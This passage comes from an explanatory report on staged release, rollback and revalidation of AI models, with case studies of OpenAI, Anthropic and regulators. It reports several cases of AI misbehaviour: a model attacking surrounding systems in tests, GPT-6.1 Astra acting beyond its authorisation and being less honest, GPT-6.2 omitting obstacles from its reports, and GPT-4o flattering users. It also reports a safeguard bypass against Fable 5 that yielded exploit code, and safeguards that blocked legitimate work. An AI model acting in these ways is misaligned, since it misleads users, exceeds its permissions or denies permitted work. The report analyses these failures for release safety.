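Alpha-spending requires a planned amount of data. An always-valid confidence sequence does not, because its intervals are wide enough to hold at every moment together. With 95% confidence, the true value stays inside all of them, however often the developer looks and whenever it stops. For a difference that is roughly normally distributed, one common version extends the interval on each side by this many standard errors:

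√[ (1 + ρ/n) · ln( (1 + n/ρ) / α² ) ]

Here n is the number of users, α is the permitted error, and ρ is a number fixed in advance that determines where the interval is most efficient. With α = 5% and ρ = 1,000, the interval extends 3.66 standard errors at 1,000 users, 3.04 at 10,000 and 3.27 at 100,000, compared with 1.96 for a single test. At 10,000 users, being able to look at any time therefore requires about 2.4 times as much data as a single test for the same precision.

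### Stopping for harm and stopping for benefit

A developer should need much stronger evidence to end a staged release early because C looks good than because it looks harmful. An early lead usually exaggerates the true gain, since a test is most likely to cross the stopping threshold when chance favors C. High ratings on the second day also can't rule out faults that take a week to appear. A mistaken pause might delay the release by only a few days. The O'Brien–Fleming plan therefore suits claims of benefit, while a rule for harm should be able to trigger a pause from the first hour.

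A developer can check for harm after every use and still limit false alarms. Suppose it will tolerate one harm in 100,000 uses and wants to react quickly if the rate is one in 10,000. It starts a counter at 1, multiplies it by 10 after each harmful use and by 0.99991 after each clean one, and pauses the release if the counter reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. If the true rate is within the tolerated limit, the chance that the counter ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

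Two cases in the first 17,900 uses, or three in the first 43,500, trigger the pause. If the true rate is one in 10,000, this rule pauses the release by the third case about 83% of the time. That is too slow for the gravest harms, for which a single confirmed case should trigger the pause.

Low thresholds are likely to cause false alarms when the developer applies them to many measures. If it checks ten independent measures ten times each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 88%. It makes sense to reserve automatic stops for a few serious failures and have people review the rest. *Statement 36* of the Australian standard advises agencies to revert automatically after critical failures they defined in advance, and to have a person decide what to do about others.

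### Soak periods

A soak period is a fixed time that a revision must stay at one stage before exposure may grow, so that slow faults can appear. A model might lose track of an instruction on the third day of a long task, accumulate errors in its memory of a user, or gradually encourage someone to rely on it. A fault that starts on a user's seventh day won't appear if each person uses C for only one day, even with a million users.

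The length of the soak period depends on how long a fault takes to develop and how long users take to report it. If a fault takes seven days to develop and users take two more to report it, the first reports arrive on day nine. The developer then has to wait for enough cases to distinguish a problem from chance. It also helps to cover at least one full week, because people use chatbots differently at weekends.

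The number of users can overstate how much a soak has tested. If 1,000 new people join each day, there are 10,000 after ten days, but only 4,000 have used C for seven days or more. If none of those 4,000 is harmed, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound for a harm that takes a week to develop at 1 person in 1,300, rather than the 1 in 3,300 obtained by counting all 10,000.

A long soak period risks less harm at low exposure. In the example service, a week at 1% covers 700,000 conversations. If one in 100,000 is harmful, that week would include 7 harmful conversations on average, while a week at 10% would include 70. The developer can therefore wait longest at the small stage and move through the larger stages more quickly, as long as they don't introduce new kinds of user. Anthropic adopted soak periods in 2026 after faults in Claude Code.

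An urgent repair may justify a shorter soak. If Vt is already harming people, each extra day of waiting prolongs a known harm, which the developer can weigh against the chance that C has a fault that takes longer to appear.

### GPT-6 Astra and the versions after it

OpenAI staged its September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra by type of customer and by capability. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

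OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Access for advanced cybersecurity work had a separate schedule, starting with a small group of testers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the wait frustrated some users and that Sam Altman apologised.

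OpenAI also began with stricter safeguards than it meant to keep. It warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to security, and said it would adjust them over time. A developer can also stage a release this way, loosening the safeguards gradually while the users and the weights stay the same. Each time the developer loosens them, it makes a revision that needs its own comparison.

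*Path to Astra* explains the order of access but gives no error limits or minimum times for moving from one group to the next. Paying users got access only a few days after the first organisations, which left little time to find faults that emerge slowly. The decision to widen access must therefore have rested mostly on offline tests and on monitoring that can stop a task in progress. In one of those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though a true attack rate of 3% would still be plausible for Astra after 100 cases without an attack.

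The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the model described earlier that OpenAI shelved on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The comparison with the version in use was enough to reject the candidate before any customer used it.

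Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. OpenAI had also seen that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted its refusals in response.

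Poor reporting to users was one of Jain's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 did worse than GPT-6 on at least one measure of such reporting. GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1's. But the press accounts of the September decision don't name the two evaluations or give a margin, so readers can't tell from them whether GPT-6.2 passed a test that GPT-6.1 had failed. A published non-inferiority margin would have let outsiders check.

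### When exposure is the wrong test

The 3/n rule assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, and attackers break that assumption. A model may refuse 300,000 dangerous requests and then comply with the next thousand because someone has found a method that works and shared it. Red-team attacks before release are better evidence of how a model will handle attackers than a long record of ordinary use without failures.

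Other harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are so severe that developers can't wait for even one case to reveal them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires the company to reduce such risks sufficiently before it deploys a model rated "High", and while it is still developing one rated "Critical". Staged release can check whether safeguards against these risks work in practice, for example by counting how often they block harmless requests, but developers need evidence that the safeguards prevent catastrophe before the release begins.

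Staging also depends on being able to revert, which a developer can't do after publishing a model's weights. OpenAI dealt with this in 2019 by releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, one size at a time. Worried about uses such as mass-produced fake news, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

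Each release gave OpenAI time to learn how people used a weaker model before it published a stronger one. But finding no misuse of the smaller model could not rule out misuse that only the larger one made practical. People ran the model on their own computers, so OpenAI also couldn't count how many times it was used, which the 3/n rule requires. When OpenAI delayed another open model in 2025, Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India reported in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Each stage of publishing weights therefore needs the evidence that a hosted model would need only for its final release.

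## Reverting to an earlier version

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw a revision only if it has kept the earlier version in working order, together with the system prompt, settings and software it ran with. It also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a reversion, such as a set number of complaints, so that staff don't have to argue about the threshold. Someone with the authority to order the reversion has to be on duty, and the developer needs enough computing capacity to serve the earlier version to all users.

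Capacity largely determines how long a rollback takes. Suppose a service needs all of its 10,000 chips at busy times, and 500 of them still run the earlier version. If the developer reloads the other 9,500 in batches of 500, and each batch takes half an hour, the rollback takes nine and a half hours. A system prompt is much faster to change because the weights don't have to be reloaded.

Automatic triggers can work quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring software had detected a rise in content flags. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, so a trigger based only on length would have missed the problem.

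### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It hasn't published the signals' weights, but an invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. If ratings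 have 10% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. Raising the ratings' weight to 20% cuts that lead to 0.2. A second increase of the same size, which would also have been harmless alone, brings the weight to 30% and puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process either, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, wasn't yet part of that process.

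OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the launch the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would probably have led to the same decision, because the ratings were biased towards flattery, which a larger sample would not correct.

Staff watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback.

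The version that OpenAI restored was less sycophantic, but probably still had the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought a full solution would need substantial changes to how developers train models. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, describes earlier warnings in emails that reached Altman and other company leaders in March. The senders believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them.

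### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Besides the stricter launch rule and the alpha phase described earlier, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The evidence that it did so is mixed. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included a sycophancy evaluation. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over honesty and unauthorised actions suggests that behaviour can now block a launch. But in August 2026, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI again gave more weight to a favourable result from real users than to a poor result in another test. The evidence from users may have been better this time, because it concerned bad responses about self-harm and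 not just whether users liked the model.

OpenAI's release notes show only partial improvement in communication. In the entry for the April 2025 update, OpenAI called the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Six weeks later, it listed known limitations for a voice update, including unexpected changes of pitch and invented background music. But the entries for updates to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant between February and May 2026 describe improvements and have no list of known limitations. None of the entries up to May 2026 mentions an alpha phase, though OpenAI could have run one without announcing it there.

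OpenAI also made a smaller mistake in January 2026. While reducing GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings, it accidentally reduced it at a third, Extended, which people choose when they want more careful answers. It corrected the error 25 days later. Checking that only the two intended settings had changed would have caught the error on the first day.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the first of the three Claude Code changes, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It restored the high default on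 7 April, after 34 days.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it faster to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the system had to reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage.

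The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. Staff often ran a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days. It later had two of its models review the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

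The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because the model tends to be wordy, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the added line in place, and Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April.

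The causes were hard to separate because the first two faults overlapped for 12 days. The effort setting affected people who kept the default, and the bug affected those who returned to an old session, so two users could have different problems on the same day. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public build. It also plans to improve its code-review tool and to restrict any prompt change meant for one model to that model. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it promised broader evaluations, soak periods and gradual release. None of the independent accounts from that spring can show whether it has kept these promises.

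An outside analysis suggests that the three changes may not fully explain the decline. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the audit as closely matching the causes Anthropic found, but the dates match less well. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports that the files came from compiler work between January and March, and that the decline began in mid-February, more than two weeks before Anthropic's first change. The number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

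The audit linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so the new model could also have caused the decline. A change in the work is another possible cause. The data come from one project and can't show which explanation is right.

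InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic deleted the harmful line. The phrases this user quoted differ from the line Anthropic published, so they may have been separate instructions.

### Rules that would have caught the faults

| Revision | What revealed the fault | Time until the developer undid it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | User feedback and internal signals | About 5 days |
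| o4-mini update | Automated monitoring | Under 7 days |
| GPT-5.2 Extended setting | Not stated | 25 days |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort | User complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | User reports, then debugging | 15 days |
| Claude Code, length limit | Broader evaluations | 4 days |

OpenAI could quickly identify the cause of GPT-4o's flattery because it had released one revision to everyone within two days and the change in behaviour was striking. The rapid release also exposed far more people. Anthropic's faults were milder and affected only some sessions, so they lasted longer. A randomised staged release would have limited exposure and allowed a clear comparison.

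For GPT-4o, the most direct rule would have been a non-inferiority margin on a sycophancy test. Such a test was feasible, since VentureBeat reported soon after the rollback that an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had already built one. But OpenAI would have had to think of measuring flattery. It could have avoided relying on this foresight with a rule to hold any update that an expert tester finds odd until someone has investigated. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if testers had objected to all five and each investigation had taken a week, the total delay would have been five weeks.

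Anthropic knew that lower reasoning effort would reduce intelligence somewhat. Setting a margin in advance would have required it to state how much intelligence it would give up for speed, but the measured loss might have been within that margin. It could have found out what users thought of the change by giving a random half of them medium effort. Suppose 5% of sessions at high effort draw a complaint and 6% at medium effort. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 6,400 sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A deadline would also have helped, such as a rule to restore the old setting if complaints were still above their earlier level after a week.

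An average over all sessions would have mostly hidden the bug in resumed ones. Suppose 5% of sessions resume after an hour's break, and the bug raises their failure rate from 10% to 20%. The overall failure rate then rises only from 10% to 10.5%, which takes about 45,500 sessions per group to detect. Comparing only resumed sessions takes about 155 per group, and 3,100 sessions of all kinds would include that many. Anthropic knew which sessions the change would affect, so it could have specified this comparison before release.

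To catch the drop in performance caused by the length limit, Anthropic needed the rule it has since adopted, a broad evaluation of every change to the prompt. If scores fell by 3 percentage points and 10% of verdicts differed between the prompts, testing both prompts on the same 700 or so questions would have been enough to detect it. Running the original tests for more weeks would have helped little if they didn't include the kind of task the limit affected.

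### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback stops further harm from the withdrawn version but doesn't undo the harm already done. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't simply be attributed to the April update, which was in use for only a few days and came weeks after the first warnings. But they show why developers can't treat a fault in a chatbot as fully reversible.

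Some effects of a faulty version remain after the developer restores the old weights. If a chatbot saves notes about its users, it keeps the notes from the faulty period. When a user returns to an old conversation, the restored model reads the withdrawn version's answers. Ratings from that period could enter later training and reward the same fault again. The developer therefore needs to record which version each conversation, note and rating came from, so that it can exclude or review them.

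A company may also have adapted its product to the revision, for example by rewording prompts and removing checks that the new version no longer needed, so going back could break the product a second time. Sometimes the developer has no exact earlier state to restore. When Anthropic deleted the length limit, it kept Opus 4.7, which it had released with that limit. This was a new combination of model and prompt, so Anthropic still needed to evaluate it.

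### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and withdrew the older model the same day. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) described the loss of the old model as users' biggest complaint. For some users, the loss mainly disrupted their work, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentions broken workflows.

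A day after the launch, Altman said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while OpenAI watched how many did. In the same post, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that the software choosing between models had failed for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the first complaints therefore concerned a fault that OpenAI could repair without bringing back the old model. VentureBeat reported that the following week OpenAI made GPT-4o available by default to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

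On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models had become warmer and more customisable. If ChatGPT had at least as many users as in April 2025, 0.1% is around half a million people. The share also understates how popular the model was among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another user revolt, partly over the new model's colder personality.

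Researchers have studied the campaign through posts under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed an emotional attachment to the model, such as treating it as a companion. Other users had spent many months adapting how they worked to GPT-4o and felt that its removal wasted that effort. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts and concluded that, for users, a technically newer version may not effectively replace the old one. Both studies cover people who chose to post under the campaign's hashtag, so they are better evidence of why users objected than of how many did.

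*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that happens, the strength of a protest doesn't show whether the model was good for the protesters. A developer can still reduce the disruption by announcing the date early and keeping both versions available for a while, so people can move their work gradually.

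Even after GPT-4o returned to service, users who selected it could not always stay on it, because from September 2025 OpenAI could switch any conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject to another model. After the final retirement, old conversations continued on newer models, and customised chatbots built on GPT-4o moved to the closest equivalent. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in such chatbots until 3 April 2026.

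### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. The US government had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. The order also covered Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected security partners. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers could return to them.

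The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass was not enough reason to recall a widely used model. The company later reported that, by its own assessment, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It also wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

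The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department had dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

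Anthropic therefore brought back a revised version of the product it had withdrawn. The company acknowledged that the classifier would stop more harmless coding requests. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a benchmark group called BridgeMind claimed a much larger effect, with the debugging score falling from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has verified these results. BridgeMind blamed the switch to Opus 4.8, but switching alone would lower the score that far only if Opus 4.8 did very badly on the same tasks. The test may also have counted interrupted requests as failures.

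Subscribers could also use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they had to buy usage credits. A developer restoring a suspended model should publish results for the old and new configurations side by side, because users who know only the product name will expect the same performance.

### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Business customers can often avoid sudden changes by pinning, which means asking for a fixed, dated version of a model. For example, gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one version, whereas chatgpt-4o-latest moved to a newer version whenever OpenAI updated the model. Pinning lets customers test a revision before adopting it and return to the old version if the new one causes trouble.

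That option lasts only until the developer retires the pinned version. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' for GPT-4.5.

Six months' notice can be short for a customer with a complicated product. A customer that needs four months to test the replacement and wants two months of real use before losing the old version has to start on the day of the announcement. The replacement may also be shut down within months, as when OpenAI recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest to customers who lost chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, then shut it down in July. Customers may sometimes be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

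Companies also need to keep their own tests. OpenAI plans to close its Evals platform, where customers can store and run evaluations, on 30 November 2026. A company that hasn't moved its tests by then would lose a way of comparing the old version with the new one.

Customers can't pin a version that the developer never offered in fixed form. In March 2025, OpenAI planned to release a dated version of its latest improvements to GPT-4o within weeks. As of August 2026, according to Wu, the most recent dated version was still from November 2024. Once chatgpt-4o-latest shut down, customers who had built products on GPT-4o's behaviour after November 2024 could no longer get it.

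### When the old version is unsafe

A developer shouldn't assume that the earlier version is safer. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers in 30 of every million conversations. A revision reduces these to 8 but introduces a new fault that causes harm in another 15. Reverting would remove the new fault but raise the total from 23 to 30. If the harms are equally serious, the developer should keep the revision in service while it repairs the new fault.

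Reverting to an earlier version restores its flaws. Undoing OpenAI's October 2025 update, for instance, would have brought back the poorer responses to people in distress. Once attackers know how to get around the old version's safeguards, restoring it unchanged lets them do so again. In the Fable 5 case, the government objected to the version already in use, so Anthropic had to change the safeguards before it could bring the model back.

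The developer can instead restore the old weights but keep the newer safety filters, or return to the old version only for subjects on which it is still safe, much as OpenAI moved sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. If neither works, the developer can disable the faulty feature, revert to an even earlier version, or suspend the service.

Each of these options is a combination that needs testing, and a developer has little time to test during an incident. The developer can prepare by running its intended fallback, with current filters in place, through every new safety test and attack for as long as that version remains the fallback. Customers with pinned versions also need a tested alternative, because OpenAI's notice periods don't apply if it has to retire a model sooner for safety or legal reasons.

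## Rules on when a revised model must be validated again

Medical regulators, the EU and two US states specify events, or triggers, after which a model needs a new assessment, and developers set their own triggers in published policies. Overly sensitive triggers make small repairs slow and expensive, but if triggers aren't sensitive enough, a model can move far from the last version checked.

### Approving changes in advance

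Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a manufacturer needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with each batch of data, that could mean a new submission several times a year. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make them without a new submission.

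The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner, and the performance the manufacturer expects. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
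- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It includes the results that a revised version must achieve.
- The impact assessment compares the device with each change to the device with none, and weighs the benefits and risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The impact assessment therefore uses the validated baseline as its reference and covers the kind of interaction that OpenAI suspected after the GPT-4o update.

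A plan doesn't cover a new intended use, a change it didn't list, or a listed change made by a different method. If a revised version misses its required results, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. A plan could cover retraining it to give fewer false alarms, but not retraining it to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, unless the plan had included that claim.

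The 2022 law also limits drift between products. Most US devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device, and a chain of such comparisons could produce bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance from one device to the next. If the older device has a change control plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan.

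### How a plan would work for one device

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse or other non-specialist how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The agency's 2021 action plan for AI software highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. In the main study of the software, eight nurses without ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the pictures good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle in 98.8% of patients and the right ventricle in 92.5%.

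The FDA's rule for this class of device requires a protocol for future changes. The manufacturer has to state how large a change in the device's specifications or use could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the manufacturer has to name the measures, passing marks and statistical methods in advance.

Suppose the plan allowed retraining on more scans as long as neither rate fell more than 2 points below the original study's (these limits are invented). A version that scored 98% and 95% could go into use, but one that scored 99% and 89% could not, despite its gain on the left ventricle. A version for children, or one that named a disease, would need a new submission regardless of its scores.

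The margin also determines how large a study each update needs. If nurses scan every patient with both versions and the verdicts differ for 10% of patients, showing that the loss is under 2 points takes about 1,550 patients, more than six times as many as the original study. With a 5-point margin, it takes about 250. The manufacturer may be able to test part of a revision on stored images, but not how nurses respond to the new instructions, so it might have to choose between a loose margin and very few updates.

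Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, considers these plans especially useful for devices designed to evolve over time. They are harder to imagine for a chatbot, because its developer may not know in advance what will need fixing. A heart-imaging company can list next year's changes and the few measures that matter, but OpenAI could hardly have planned a fix for flattery before it discovered the problem. A plan could still cover routine revisions, such as new filter thresholds or a different default reasoning effort.

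### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers large-scale ("systemic") risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

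Measure 1.2 of the chapter sets up two levels of checking. Throughout a model's life, the provider runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses to answer, or which tools it can use. If the results are worrying, the provider must investigate more broadly or in more depth.

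In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether it is acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The provider must complete a full assessment at least once before the model goes on the market, but needn't repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

The provider also sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which explains why the risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Measure 7.6 reopens the assessment when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the reasoning. It gives five examples:

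- One of the conditions named in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (what it has the means to do) have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computing per answer.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
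- New findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or better tests have become available.

If the cause is a deliberate change, the provider has to finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. For other causes, it has a reasonable time to finish. Separately, a provider updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

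Measure 7.6 covers propensities as well as capabilities, so it applies to changes in behaviour even when the model becomes no more skilled. It would apply to a revision that made a model much more manipulative, but not to one that made it worse at school physics, because that creates no systemic risk.

The word "materially" leaves the first judgement to the provider, but the provider has to check whether the last report's reasoning still holds. Ten small revisions since that report therefore count together, even if none was material alone.

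### Can a chain of "similarly safe" models drift?

A clause in the Code reduces the work for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the clause is meant for families of models released together. If Anthropic shows that its large model, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it can put most of its effort into Opus.

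The comparison starts from a safe reference model. To serve as one, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025, or it completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
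3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its systemic risks unacceptable.

A new model is then similarly safe or safer, for a particular risk, if it passes three tests against that reference:

1. The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider can disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
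3. There are no known differences in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The provider must set a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information. A model that passes doesn't need independent external evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the provider doesn't have to publish a summary of its report.

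These benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so higher scores are worse. Suppose model A scores 50 on a test of hazardous biology, and the provider treats gains of up to 1 point as minor. Model B scores 51, which is a minor change from A. Model C scores 52, which is a minor change from B but not from A. After ten such revisions, the score is 60.

Being similarly safe excuses B from outside evaluation but not from the full assessment. If the provider completes that assessment for B and the AI Office receives the report, B meets the first condition and can serve as the reference for C. None of the three tests requires comparing C with A, so the text doesn't rule out a chain in which each model is compared only with the one before it.

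The full assessment limits drift along the chain because it measures each model against levels of acceptable risk that the provider has set in its safety framework, which don't depend on the previous model. At some point a model in the chain should fail that assessment even though it resembles its predecessor. The fixed level of performance in Feng's method works the same way. The protection is weaker if the provider sets the levels loosely or relaxes them later, and the chapter doesn't limit how many models in a row may go without outside evaluation.

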